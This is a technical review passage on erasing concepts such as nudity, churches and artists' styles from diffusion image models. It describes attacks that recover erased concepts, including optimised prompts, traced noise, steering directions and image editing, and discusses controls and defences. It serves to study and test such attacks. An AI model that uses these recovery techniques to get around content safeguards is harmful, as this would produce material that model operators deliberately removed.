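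This is weak evidence that the seeds lie close together. Stable Diffusion's noise has 16,384 entries, and two independent draws are almost always between 177 and 185 apart. Among 4,000 draws, hardly any has a near neighbour, so the map has little closeness to preserve. The researchers also interpolated between the points to make a smooth surface, which would have peaks even if the successful seeds were scattered at random. Redrawing the map with the scores shuffled among the points would show how much of the pattern is real.

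A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. For example, a model might draw a church whenever the noise matches some faint pattern, such as a slightly brighter column in the middle. If the match has to be more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, about 1 seed in 100 qualifies. These seeds all match the pattern and occupy a definite part of the noise space, but they are still about 181 apart, so they would not form a cluster.

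Research on unerased models supports the idea that starting noises have lasting tendencies like this. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) generated about 46 million images from 1,024 seeds and more than 22,000 prompts. A classifier correctly identified the seed used for an image more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures or large areas of sky. With the same seed, an object's position and size stayed much the same when its description changed slightly.

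This suggests that erased concepts may return because some starting noises tend to produce a layout that suits, for example, a church, and the erased model then completes it. UCE models often did this when the original model supplied the first few steps. Nobody seems to have tested whether the seeds that bring churches back tend to produce such layouts, or whether the same seeds bring them back across different prompts.

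### What one image per prompt can establish

Testing each prompt with one seed can estimate how often a model fails across a set of prompts, especially if the set is large and each prompt has a different seed. If every prompt uses the same seed, that seed's tendencies affect all the results, and adding prompts does not average them out. Either way, one image does not show that a particular prompt is safe. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, a tester needs to generate 299 images from it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

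In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) found a related problem with optimised text. They erased sexual content from SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, and ran three text attacks with increasing numbers of queries. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for both ESD and UCE. With 10,000, it was 8% for ESD and 65% for UCE, and still rising.

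They propose measuring leakage as a probability over both text and noise:

$$p=\Pr_{x,\,\xi}\big(\text{the image generated from } x \text{ and } \xi \text{ shows the concept}\big),$$

where x is a text embedding drawn from a neighbourhood of the concept and ξ is the sampling noise. An inequality due to Hoeffding gives the number of images needed. To ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true rate is no more than a margin e above the measured one, a tester needs

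$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

independent images. With e = 0.015 and δ = 0.004, this is about 12,270 images per concept.

Even that many images would leave a margin of 1.5 percentage points, too wide to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible rate, so its margin is wider than necessary when the rate is near zero. If none of the 12,270 images showed the concept, the exact calculation for independent draws would put the true rate below 0.045% at the same confidence.

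Independent samples are also hard to get. Mansi and colleagues used about 600 prompts per concept, with around 20 images from each. Images from the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, as the nudity results show, so 20 images from one prompt provide less information about other prompts than 20 images from different prompts would.

The certificate gives an upper bound on average leakage that accounts for classifier errors. Attackers can exceed this bound because they choose their inputs and can search outside the sampled neighbourhood. In 4 of 36 comparisons, at least one text attack had a higher success rate than the certified bound.

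### What a successful noise proves

An ordinary seed contains no information about churches, and picking the one success out of 500 draws adds almost none. A clear church must therefore come from the erased model's own knowledge, as in the added-noise test. Because the prompt includes the word "church", the result also shows that the model can still get from that word to a picture of a church with some starting noises.

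IVO's noise is different because it is initially derived from a photograph, so some of the recovered concept may come from the noise itself, as in the inversion tests. The gradient steps then add information from the original model, which can still generate the concept. Random-start IVO removes the photograph's contribution but not the original model's. Its 60.8% on ESD is therefore better evidence that the erased model retained the concept than the full attack's 95.4%, but weaker evidence than the erased model generating a church from an ordinary seed.

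A failure to recover the concept is more informative when the test is more demanding. If ordinary seeds never produce the concept, the model may still hold knowledge that the prompt no longer reaches. A model erased with STEREO drew no garbage trucks in 200 images from ordinary seeds, but *TINA+* recovered them in 66% of attempts. IVO is a more demanding test because it searches harder and supplies more help, and it succeeded at least 57% of the time against each of the eight existing erasure methods.

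## Telling retained knowledge from a copied input

The usual case for retained knowledge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Given a certain input, the erased model produced a picture of a church.
2. A model that knew nothing about churches could not have produced that picture from that input.
3. So the erased model still knows something about churches.

The first premise depends on the detector and the second on the input, which is where the tests differ most. The second premise is almost certainly true if the input was the word "church" and an ordinary seed, but it is false if the input was a church photograph with a little noise added, because any model that can remove noise from images would return a church.

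Researchers have often assumed that a model that produces an erased concept must still know it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* justifies its inpainting test on the grounds that a model with no knowledge of a concept should not correctly fill in a masked picture of it. The original *TINA* paper treats the recovery of Van Gogh's style as proof that the model retains the visual knowledge. The alternative explanation is reproduction, in which the input already contained the concept and the model passed it through.

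### What a traced noise carries

Experiments on unerased models show that the noise DDIM inversion recovers from an image retains some information about that image. *There and Back Again* (2024) compares the random noise used to generate a set of images with the noise recovered from them by inversion. In plain areas, such as a clear sky, the recovered values are closer to zero and vary less, so the recovered noise roughly indicates where those areas are.

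Noise traced back from an image can carry the image's style too. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) traced a sketch back to its noise and generated a new image from that noise with a prompt asking for a photo. The result still looked like a sketch. If an erased model produces a Van Gogh-style image when it starts from noise traced from a Van Gogh painting, some of the style may likewise come from the noise.

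In the extreme case, the denoiser's knowledge makes no difference at all. Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, keep two copies of the latent, x and y, and use each to update the other. Leaving out a mixing step that keeps the copies close together, a sampling step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-C_2\,\epsilon(y_t)}{C_1},\qquad y_{t-1}=\frac{y_t-C_2\,\epsilon(x_{t-1})}{C_1},$$

with the same C₁ and C₂ as in DDIM inversion. To go backwards, the tester first computes y_t from the second equation, where everything else is known, and then x_t from the first. Both steps are exact for any function ε, including a useless one.

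On 5,000 captioned photographs, EDICT's mean squared error was 0.015 with or without the caption, the same as for encoding and decoding a picture with no diffusion in between. DDIM inversion's error was 0.030 without a prompt and 0.420 with the caption at full guidance strength. Apart from rounding errors, an erased model tested with EDICT would reproduce a church photograph even when the prompt said "church", whatever the erasure had done to its weights. A more accurate inversion can therefore make a successful reconstruction weaker evidence that the model retained the concept.

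### An untrained network that recovers the concept

*TINA+* tested the second premise directly by replacing Stable Diffusion's trained U-Net with one whose weights were random, which contains no learned concepts. It ran four versions of inversion on this network, using 50 pictures for each of two concepts. This is a negative control, so every success is a false positive. The similarity columns compare each output with its target picture using DINOv2 features, and higher values mean the two are more alike.

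| Inversion method | Van Gogh: success | Van Gogh: similarity | Taylor Swift: success | Taylor Swift: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM, empty prompt | 48% | 0.725 | 86% | 0.695 |
| *TINA* | 60% | 0.769 | 88% | 0.730 |
| *TINA* with a noised start | 28% | 0.633 | 60% | 0.588 |
| *TINA+* | 0% | 0.434 | 0% | 0.400 |

The second premise is false for the first two methods. An untrained network "recovered" the identity in nearly nine out of ten attempts, so a similar rate on an erased model would not show that the model had retained the identity. The more accurate inversion also produced more false positives than the plain one, as the EDICT argument suggests.

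This affects some earlier results more than others. Weng and colleagues' white-box inversion test used plain DDIM with an empty prompt and had no control of this kind, so its rates above 90% could come largely from copying. *TINA+* gives stronger evidence of retained knowledge because its false-positive rate fell to zero. For each concept, no successes in 50 attempts means the true false-positive rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

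### The energy constraint

*TINA+* differs from *TINA* in two ways, and the more important one concerns the latent's energy, the sum of its squared entries. Suppose z₀ is the latent of the target picture, with energy S₀, and D is the number of entries, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion. If someone adds Gaussian noise to z₀ in the normal way, the energy at step t has the mean and variance

$$m_t=a_tS_0+(1-a_t)D,\qquad v_t=2(1-a_t)^2D+4a_t(1-a_t)S_0.$$

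*TINA+* measures how many standard deviations a traced latent lies from that mean and adds a penalty if it falls too far below:

$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad L_{\text{energy}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-\tau)^2.$$

The tolerance τ allows the modest deviations that inversion normally produces. Excess energy has no penalty, because the untrained network's main failure was a severe shortage of it.

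A simple calculation shows how such a shortage can arise. Ordinary noising would raise the energy of a church latent from 12,000 to about 15,200 halfway through Stable Diffusion's schedule and 16,400 at the end. If a network predicts noise values near zero, each inversion step mostly just shrinks the latent. Its energy falls to about 3,300 at the halfway point and 56 at the end, which are 72 and 90 standard deviations too low. The resulting "noise" is a very faint copy of the church, and sampling with the same network scales it back up into the original picture. The energy measured with the untrained U-Net also fell when it should have risen, so that network probably behaved in much the same way.

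The constraint rules out this shortcut. A network that predicts no noise multiplies its starting latent by about 15 over a full run, so a latent with normal energy comes out far too strong to be a proper picture. The researchers applied the penalty during the search rather than using it to reject traces afterwards, because a rejected trace would still have produced a recognisable picture. On unerased Stable Diffusion, the traced latents for the Van Gogh pictures followed the expected energy closely enough that the penalty stayed inactive.

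The second change in *TINA+* is to begin the trace from the picture with some fresh noise already added. A network that cannot remove noise leaves it in the output, which probably explains why this change alone reduced the false positives but did not eliminate them.

However, the energy constraint does not rule out all copying. The imaginary denoiser from the inversion tests, which always predicts the same random pattern, subtracts a normal amount of noise. Its traced latents therefore have normal energy at every step, and it would pass the constraint even though it contains no knowledge of any concept. The noised start would make its church image somewhat grainy, but the church would still be there. The constraint mainly tests whether the network predicts noise of roughly the right size, which any properly trained denoiser does.

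Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood score also measures only length, so it has the same strength and weakness. The noise for one of their church pictures scored 23,050, which corresponds to an energy of about 16,000, only about two standard deviations below the average for random noise. Their reconstruction of that picture therefore did not rely on a collapsed latent, but it could still have relied on a more ordinary-looking copy.

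### Trained models that never saw the concept

An untrained U-Net is a weak control because it lacks much more than the concept of a church. It also cannot draw edges, stone or sky, which a model that had truly lost churches could still draw. A better control would be a model trained normally on everything except churches, but nobody seems to have run *TINA+* on one.

The closest published experiment is in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It used DDIM inversion to reconstruct 1,000 test pictures of other subjects with a model trained only on pictures of dogs. The middle column below gives the mean absolute error. The last column gives the average energy of the noises produced by inversion as a share of the energy of random noise, calculated from the distances and angles the paper reports.

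| Pictures | Reconstruction error | Energy of traced noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | 94% |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 96% |
| Churches | 0.074 | 95% |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 95% |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 97% |

The dog model reconstructed churches as accurately as dogs. The noises for churches had at least as much energy as those for dogs, so an energy threshold at the end of the trace that accepted the dogs would also accept the churches. This is strong evidence that a trained model can copy a concept absent from its training data without the collapse that *TINA+* detects.

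The experiment by Zhu and colleagues does not prove that *TINA+* would give false positives on such a model. The dog model works directly on pixels and takes no text, and they measured pixel error instead of using a classifier to identify what the pictures showed. They also did not use a noised start, which would have forced the model to remove some noise from a picture of a church by itself. But the experiment does make a zero rate on an untrained network much less reassuring.

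A simple linear classifier separated the dog model's noises for church pictures from its noises for dog pictures with 99% accuracy, so the unfamiliar pictures did leave traces that measuring energy does not detect. This suggests that a stricter test could look for such traces. Before using it to test erasure, researchers would need to know how separable the two sets of noises are on a model trained on both subjects.

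In the other result, Zhu and colleagues added increasing amounts of randomness to the sampling, and a reconstructed human face gradually turned into something like a dog. This makes sense because fresh noise destroys part of the information in the starting noise, and the model has to fill the gap with what it learned in training. If an erased model retained the concept of a church, it should keep producing churches about as often as the original model does when randomness is added.

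Varied outputs don't prove that a model has retained a concept either. Zhu and colleagues also generated new pictures of subjects a model had not seen, by mixing traced noises without changing the model's weights. The procedure needed 1,000 example pictures, so the examples supplied much of the information. Still, the result weakens the argument, made for the optimised pictures of the RECALL attack, that varied outputs must come from the erased model's memory.

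*VisualErase* reports a 0% success rate for *TINA+* on Van Gogh's style in a model erased with the paper's own method, which is some evidence that *TINA+* can fail on a trained network. However, VisualErase trains a model to turn pictures of the concept into pictures without it, which would interfere with copying an input as well as with using retained knowledge. A model that had never been trained on Van Gogh's work, and had not had this erasure training, might copy his style quite well.

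Retraining a large model without churches is expensive, but researchers could approximate the control by choosing an object that did not exist when developers collected the training images. They could run *TINA+* on the original model with photographs of that object. If the method reproduced the object as reliably as it does an erased church, the test would not be measuring retained knowledge.

### Supplying a direction instead of a picture

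In their SAE-Audit experiments with sparse autoencoders, Shi and colleagues give the erased model much less information than a traced noise would. They add one fixed vector to its activations at each of three blocks of the network. Each vector is the same for every position in the picture, every sampling step and every prompt, so it cannot specify a layout.

The researchers built the directions from three groups of scenes, chose their strength on a fourth and measured success on a fifth. They used the same seeds throughout, so only the scenes were new. As a control, they assigned the same values to an equal number of randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the real direction scored higher than the random one in a paired test and the share of images in which the concept returned was at least 20 percentage points higher.

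The full study covers 13 concepts and six erasure methods. Eleven of the 78 combinations had too few usable images, often because plain prompts still produced the concept, and the rest came out as follows:

| Kind of concept | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 |

In all five cases where a style was recovered, the style was Seurat's. A further check on two of these cases found that the detector's result was sensitive to a competing label, pointillism, so the detector may have been responding to dots of paint more than to Seurat's style. The sparse directions, which use features selected by an autoencoder, never recovered Monet's style. But a direction made from the plain average difference in activations, without that selection, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet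 and Kirchner. The sparse directions therefore seem to describe styles poorly, and their failures don't show that erasure removes styles more thoroughly than objects.

The object results should also be discounted somewhat. Bicycles came back in every image for several methods, but Shi and colleagues found that repeated bicycle frames had often replaced the person in the prompt. Pushing every part of the picture in the same direction could easily have that effect. This may be why bicycles did not follow the same pattern as cats and fire hydrants, which came back far less often after ESD-u than after edits to cross-attention. In other cases, the detector accepted images that showed cat fur but no cat.

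Test results had also influenced some design choices, so the researchers call the main comparison exploratory. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new images of cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none of 48 for the random direction. The earlier rate had been 76%. In a separate sample, human raters found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction. A small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer transformer model, showed little difference (11 of 48 against 8 of 48).

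The random directions rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size revives the concept. They can't show whether the cat comes from the model or from the supplied direction, because only the real direction contains information about cats. That direction can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the amount of retained knowledge as unresolved.

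Even so, when a whole cat appears in the right scene, the erased model must have determined the placement of the head and legs. That is better evidence of retained knowledge than a reconstructed photograph. Again, there is no control that gives the same kind of direction to a model trained without images of cats.

### Tests ranked by what they supply

The tests in the following table run roughly from the least concept information supplied to the most.

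| Test | What the tester supplies about the concept | How a model without the concept might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seeds | Its name | Detector error |
| Extra noise, best of 24 images | Its name and under 5 bits of selection | Detector error, made likelier by selection |
| Optimised prompt | A few tokens, each worth under 16 bits | Combining other things into a lookalike |
| Learned embedding | One vector of 768 numbers, reused for every image | Combining known parts that the vector describes |
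| SAE-Audit | One fixed vector at each of three blocks | Building the concept from the direction |
| Image-prompt adapter | 3,072 numbers from a picture | Following the summary, with help from the adapter's weights |
| Handover after 5 of 50 steps | A faint layout from the original model | Sharpening the layout |
| Inpainting or a lightly noised picture | Most of a picture | Copying and cleaning up |
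| Traced noise | 16,384 numbers, enough for a whole picture | Copying |

The numbers are upper limits on how much information an input can hold, and an input may hold less. An ordinary seed also has 16,384 entries, but they contain no information about churches. It also matters whether the tester prepares one input for all images or a new one for each. A learned embedding has to work with many different seeds, so it can't contain the layout of any particular image.

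Learned embeddings fall between retained knowledge and a copied input. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used Textual Inversion to find embeddings that recover erased concepts from models produced by seven erasure methods. It used only the erased models' own components and concluded that the methods probably just filter the input. That is plausible for most of them, but researchers originally developed Textual Inversion to teach a model about new objects from a few photographs, so a learned embedding can also describe something unfamiliar in terms of what the model already knows. A fair control would be to learn an embedding for an object the model had never seen.

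For some erasure methods, the tests near the top of the table are enough to show that the model retains the concept. UCE and ESD models still generate churches from ordinary seeds, so they retain the concept whether or not inversion copies its input. AdvUnlearn keeps the original denoiser, so the denoiser's knowledge is intact. This makes AdvUnlearn a positive control for *TINA+*, which succeeds on it as expected.

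It is unclear whether STEREO and Scissorhands retain erased knowledge. Both resist text attacks on most concepts, yet *TINA+* recovers most of their erased objects. They could contain knowledge that only a very specific input can reach, or they could be copying the input as the dog model does. For STEREO, the handover after 10 steps suggests some retained knowledge, because gradient ascent rarely completed the same kind of layout. For Scissorhands, inversion is almost the only evidence of retained knowledge, and fine-tuning on church pictures restored almost nothing. It is reasonable to leave the Scissorhands case open without a trained control.

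### Harm without retained knowledge

Whether a model retains a concept is a separate question from whether someone can misuse the model to produce it. The difference is clearest in photo editing. Wallace and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, with no concepts erased, to change the breed of a dog in a photograph while keeping the written message in the picture legible. The model only had to preserve the message, because it was already in the photograph.

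An erased model could also copy a person's face from an input image. A user could upload a photograph of someone whose name no longer works in prompts and ask for a different setting or different clothes. The result could harm that person even if the model's training data contained no images of them. Similarly, a model could produce variations on an uploaded painting even if it had learned nothing about the painter.

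Retained knowledge can also do little practical harm. *TINA+* needs full access to the model's weights and returns roughly the picture the tester started with, so it is useful mainly as a diagnostic. Even a perfect success rate would not by itself mean the model is dangerous. Recovery from ordinary seeds is more serious in practice because the user needs no starting picture.

The two questions therefore need different baselines. To find out what a model retains, a tester should compare it with a model that never learned the concept. This is the comparison that matters to a painter who wants their work out of the model. To find out how much harm the model adds, the tester should compare its output with the images the user already had and those they could have made with another image editor. A company that lets users edit photographs needs this second comparison, and it will have to check uploaded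 pictures as well as prompts, however complete the erasure is.

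## Erasure methods designed to resist image and noise inputs

Checking uploaded images can protect a hosted service, but not a model whose weights anyone can download. Several teams have therefore tried to make the model itself resist images and starting noise that could bring back an erased concept. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from the teams that designed them, so it matters which inputs each team tested.

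### Training on pictures as well as words

Co-Erasing keeps the form of ESD's training target but trains the model to move away from pictures of the concept as well as its name. Li and colleagues generate the pictures with the original model, using 200 for nudity, and train on one at each step.

A picture of a church usually contains other things, such as trees, and training on the whole picture could damage those too. Co-Erasing therefore filters the picture's features through the concept's name:

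$$c_{\text{image}}=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where Q comes from the picture, and K and V both come from the word "church". In the published example, the filter highlights the cross and the Gothic windows and ignores the trees. As written, though, the formula returns a weighted average of the rows of V, which are text features. The picture only sets the weights. If the code follows the formula, the filtered input carries much less visual information than an ordinary image prompt.

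The table shows how each ingredient affected nudity erasure. The two middle columns give success rates, and a lower FID means better images overall.

| Training input | Plain prompts | Optimised prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only (ESD) | 20.4% | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| Name and unfiltered picture | 4.3% | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| Filtered picture only | 4.2% | 27.1% | 24.6 |
| Name and filtered picture | 0.9% | 17.0% | 18.8 |

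Pictures clearly make the erasure more robust, and the filter restores most of the lost image quality. But all of the attacks use text, so the results don't show how the model responds to image inputs.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the loss sets a target only for a conditioned prediction, so, like ESD, it does not constrain the empty-prompt prediction. Second, the training pictures came from the model itself, and Li and colleagues found that these differ statistically from real photographs. Training on real photographs worked less well, with optimised prompts succeeding in 33.9% of attempts. A user who uploads a photograph therefore supplies a kind of picture that the better version, trained on generated pictures, never saw in training.

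### Pulling the empty-prompt prediction towards the concept

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, started from a failure in photo editing. They gave a picture of Pikachu to an ESD model with Pikachu erased and used the editing tool LEDITS++ to add sunglasses. The model produced Pikachu in sunglasses because the editing prompt didn't mention Pikachu and so didn't trigger the erasure.

ACE keeps ESD's loss and adds a target for the empty-prompt prediction:

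$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,\varnothing)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,\varnothing)+\eta_u\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The plus sign looks like a mistake, because it moves the prediction towards the concept. It makes sense once guidance comes in. For any prompt p, the guidance formula can be rearranged as

$$\tilde\epsilon=s\,\epsilon(z_t,p)-(s-1)\,\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing),$$

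so the sampler subtracts s − 1 times whatever the empty-prompt prediction contains.

In the earlier example, the original model predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 1.0 for "church". Suppose it predicts 0.3 for the editing prompt "add snow". At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. If ACE raises the empty-prompt prediction to 1.0 and leaves the "add snow" prediction at 0.3, the sampler uses 1.0 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 1.0) = −4.25, so every guided prompt now pushes the image away from churches.

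By the same arithmetic, the protection fails when the prompt is empty. Guidance then has no effect, so the sampler uses 1.0, the original model's prediction for "church". The protection also fails at a guidance scale of 1, because the empty-prompt prediction drops out of the formula. A negative prompt may also bypass the altered prediction, since it usually replaces the empty prompt in the formula.

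Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their target raises the risk of the concept appearing in images made without a prompt. Their final version also subtracts the direction of a randomly chosen related concept, such as another cartoon character. This limits the damage to related concepts, but the formula still contains the term that pulls towards the erased concept. *TINA+* traces and regenerates pictures using the prediction the model makes without a prompt, so ACE might do worse against it than a method that leaves that prediction unchanged, though nobody seems to have published a test of this.

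For the editing tests, Wang and colleagues erased ten cartoon characters, one per model. They made 15 pictures of each character with Stable Diffusion 3 and edited each picture in 11 ways with LEDITS++, which traces a picture back to noise before changing it. The table gives the edited picture's CLIP similarity to the character's name and its visual distance from the unedited picture.

| Method | Erased character: similarity | Erased character: distance | Other characters: similarity | Other characters: distance |
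|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 0.308 | 0.063 | 0.308 | 0.063 |
| ESD | 0.306 | 0.042 | 0.307 | 0.041 |
| RECE | 0.300 | 0.066 | 0.303 | 0.054 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.310 | 0.011 | 0.311 | 0.010 |
| ACE | 0.274 | 0.168 | 0.303 | 0.070 |

ESD and RECE hardly affect edits of the erased character. AdvUnlearn returns every picture almost unchanged, so it stops people from editing anything. ACE is the only one of these methods that treats the erased character differently from other characters, and it leaves edits of those other characters close to normal.

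ACE lowers the similarity by 0.034 in editing but by 0.126 when the model generates the character from a plain prompt. An edit has to keep part of the original picture, which explains some of the gap. The main results don't include a detection rate, so we can't tell how many edited pictures still show a recognisable character.

An ablation supports the reasoning behind ACE. With ESD's loss alone, the similarity was 0.301. Adding the empty-prompt target lowered it to 0.285, and holding the predictions for related concepts fixed lowered it to 0.274. Without that last step, the empty-prompt target seems to change the prompted predictions as well, which shrinks the difference that guidance amplifies.

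Erasing nudity with ACE only slightly degraded other images, raising FID from 14.1 to 14.7. ACE uses no adversarial training, yet three text attacks succeeded against it in 19.6% of attempts on average, compared with 62.1% against ESD and 16.5% against AdvUnlearn. In the independent tests with 20 ordinary seeds, however, ACE failed about as often as ESD.

### Redirecting both predictions to a picture without the concept

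VisualErase also trains the empty-prompt prediction, but in the opposite direction from ACE. Xiang and colleagues pair each picture of the concept with an edited copy that keeps the scene but removes the concept. For Van Gogh's style, they took 100 paintings and used ControlNet to make ten photorealistic versions of each with the same layout.

During training, they add noise ε to the latent of the original picture, z_src, and ask the denoiser for the noise prediction that would lead to the counterpart's latent, z_ref. Setting the sampler's estimate of the finished latent equal to z_ref and solving for the noise gives

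$$\epsilon_{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}}\,\big(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Substituting the noising formula for z_t gives the second form, which shows that the model learns to treat the concept as extra noise to remove.

Suppose that one entry of the latent is 1.0 in the painting and 0.4 in the photorealistic version, a difference of 0.6, and that the added noise is 0.5. Halfway through Stable Diffusion's schedule, the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.62, so the target for the noise prediction is 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.87. The sampler then removes the added noise and the painted look together.

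The model learns this target for both the picture's caption and the empty prompt. A third term, the retention loss, keeps the model's predictions on the counterparts close to those of the original model. Training took 14.2 minutes on one H100 graphics card, not counting the time to prepare the pairs. STEREO took 30.0 minutes.

Xiang and colleagues then removed parts of the method and measured the effect on Van Gogh's style:

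| What the training includes | *TINA+* success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no erasure | 76% | 14.0 |
| Prompted prediction | 66% | 16.0 |
| Empty-prompt prediction | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with the retention loss | 0% | 14.7 |

This is the most direct evidence so far of what a text-keyed loss leaves unchanged. Every trained version used the same pictures and trained the same layers. Training only the prompted prediction barely affected text-free recovery, even though the training used pictures of the concept. This suggests a weakness in Co-Erasing, which also trains on pictures but sets no target for the empty-prompt prediction.

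Robustness also depends on which layers are trained. When the researchers used the full loss but trained only the key and value matrices that UCE edits, *TINA+* succeeded in 46% of attempts. Training all of cross-attention, including the queries, reduced that to 2%.

The next table compares success rates for three kinds of concept. Each cell gives the rate for the most successful of six text attacks, then the rate for *TINA+*.

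| Model | Van Gogh | Celebrity identity | Nudity, study's own detector | Nudity, NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 96% / 76% | 100% / 100% | 70.5% / 42.4% | 100% / 100% |
| ESD | 32% / 60% | 98% / 96% | 46.5% / 39.0% | 76.1% / 86.4% |
| STEREO | 4% / 46% | 0% / 94% | 1.1% / 47.5% | 25.4% / 97.5% |
| VisualErase | 0% / 0% | 8% / 6% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 30.5% / 19.5% |

The last two columns show results for the same nudity attacks from two different detectors. Xiang and colleagues built a stricter detector because NudeNet kept flagging blurred or censored images, clothed people and armour. They set its thresholds on 83 labelled images, where it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of 19 true cases. It also flags nudity in only 42.4% of *TINA+* attempts on the unerased model. The true rate for VisualErase is probably between the two detectors' figures. Even by NudeNet's count, text-free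 attacks succeed far less often against VisualErase than against STEREO, but the best text attack succeeds slightly more often.

For the celebrity, three text attacks produced eight images that the detector counted as successes. The researchers judged that none of these images showed her, but they report the success rates without correcting for this.

The 0% for Van Gogh does not prove that the model has lost the style. To turn a Van Gogh painting into a photograph, a network has to respond to whatever makes the painting look like a Van Gogh. VisualErase may therefore have taught the model to avoid the style whenever it appears, rather than to forget it. Fine-tuning on a few paintings would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study includes no such test.

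Most of the VisualErase team also designed *TINA+*, and the empty-prompt loss trains the very prediction that *TINA+* uses. None of the seven attacks was adapted to the defence. A tester who knew how it worked could trace the picture under another harmless prompt, or use image-to-image generation or an adapter.

Objects remain mostly untested. The study shows a few successful examples for tench but gives no rates, because the ImageNet classifier labelled fishing scenes, blurred shapes and other fish as tench. *TINA+* also used an ImageNet classifier for its tench results, so some of those recoveries may have been false positives too.

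VisualErase lowers general image quality only slightly, with an FID of 14.7 after erasing Van Gogh and 15.5 after erasing nudity, compared with 14.0 before erasure. But the study doesn't report how well the model still paints in other artists' styles. Side effects seem most likely in those styles, since the training turns paintings into photographs.

### Training on the noise that still fails

Ordinary erasure training picks starting noises at random. If only 1 noise in 20 still leads to the concept, most training steps use noises that already produce images without it. Komaei Koma and colleagues concentrate training on the noises that still produce the concept.

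Adaptive noise sampling draws 20 noises at each step and generates an image from each. A classifier gives each image a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the presence of the concept. The method then trains on the four highest-scoring noises and weights each one's loss by its score.

The weights come from importance sampling, a standard way to compute an average over one distribution using samples from another. Ideally, the training would draw noises x from a distribution that favours those leading to the concept,

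$$U(x)=\frac{A(x)\,N(x)}{Z},$$

where N is the usual Gaussian density and Z is the average score over all noises. Nobody can sample from U directly. But averaging a loss L over U gives the same result as drawing ordinary noises and multiplying each loss by A/Z:

$$\int L(x)\,U(x)\,dx=\int \frac{A(x)}{Z}\,L(x)\,N(x)\,dx.$$

The method estimates Z by the mean score of the 20 images. For example, if two images score 0.9 and the other 18 score 0.05, the mean is 0.135. The two high-scoring images, which are the failures, get weights of about 6.7, and the others get about 0.37. The noises that produced the two failures then supply two thirds of the training signal instead of 10%. The method only approximates this weighted average because it trains on just the top four images, which discards some of the remaining signal.

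As the concept disappears, A and Z both approach zero, so the method adds 0.0001 to the denominator. If every image scores 0.00001, this makes the weights about 0.09 instead of 1, so training weakens when there is little left to erase.

Komaei Koma and colleagues added this to four existing methods. The table gives failure rates on the 20-seed nudity test, the share of church prompts that still produced a church, and the average accuracy on objects the models were supposed to keep. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary noise sampling and the second is for adaptive sampling.

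| Method | Nudity failures | Churches | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% → 5.0% | 2.6% → 2.2% | 70.7% → 71.5% |
| ACE | 12.3% → 1.5% | 1.8% → 5.4% | 78.6% → 79.1% |
| EAP | 28.6% → 16.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 75.6% → 76.8% |
| Receler | 17.3% → 8.2% | 0.4% → 4.4% | 72.5% → 79.9% |

The nudity results are good, and they don't seem to come from fooling the detector, because the classifier that guided the training was different from the one that scored the results. Guiding the training with CLIP instead of NudeNet also worked almost as well.

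Object erasure, by contrast, became slightly weaker for three of the four methods, averaged over ten objects. With adaptive sampling, a user who asked Receler for 20 images of churches would have a 59% chance of getting at least one church, compared with 8% before. For ACE, the chance would rise from 30% to 67%. The researchers describe the weaker erasure as a minor trade-off for keeping other objects intact.

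The number of training steps may explain part of this trade-off. ACE and EAP normally train for 2,000 steps, but the adaptive versions used 500 and 300. Whichever noises are used, fewer updates would tend to preserve both other objects and more of the erased one. Training with ordinary noises for the same number of steps as the adaptive versions would separate the effect of the noises from that of shorter training.

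The results for artistic styles look too regular to rely on. Accuracy on other styles rises by exactly 2.12 percentage points for nine of the ten erased styles with EAP, and by exactly 2.51 points for nine of the ten with ESD. Separate measurements on thousands of generated images should vary more.

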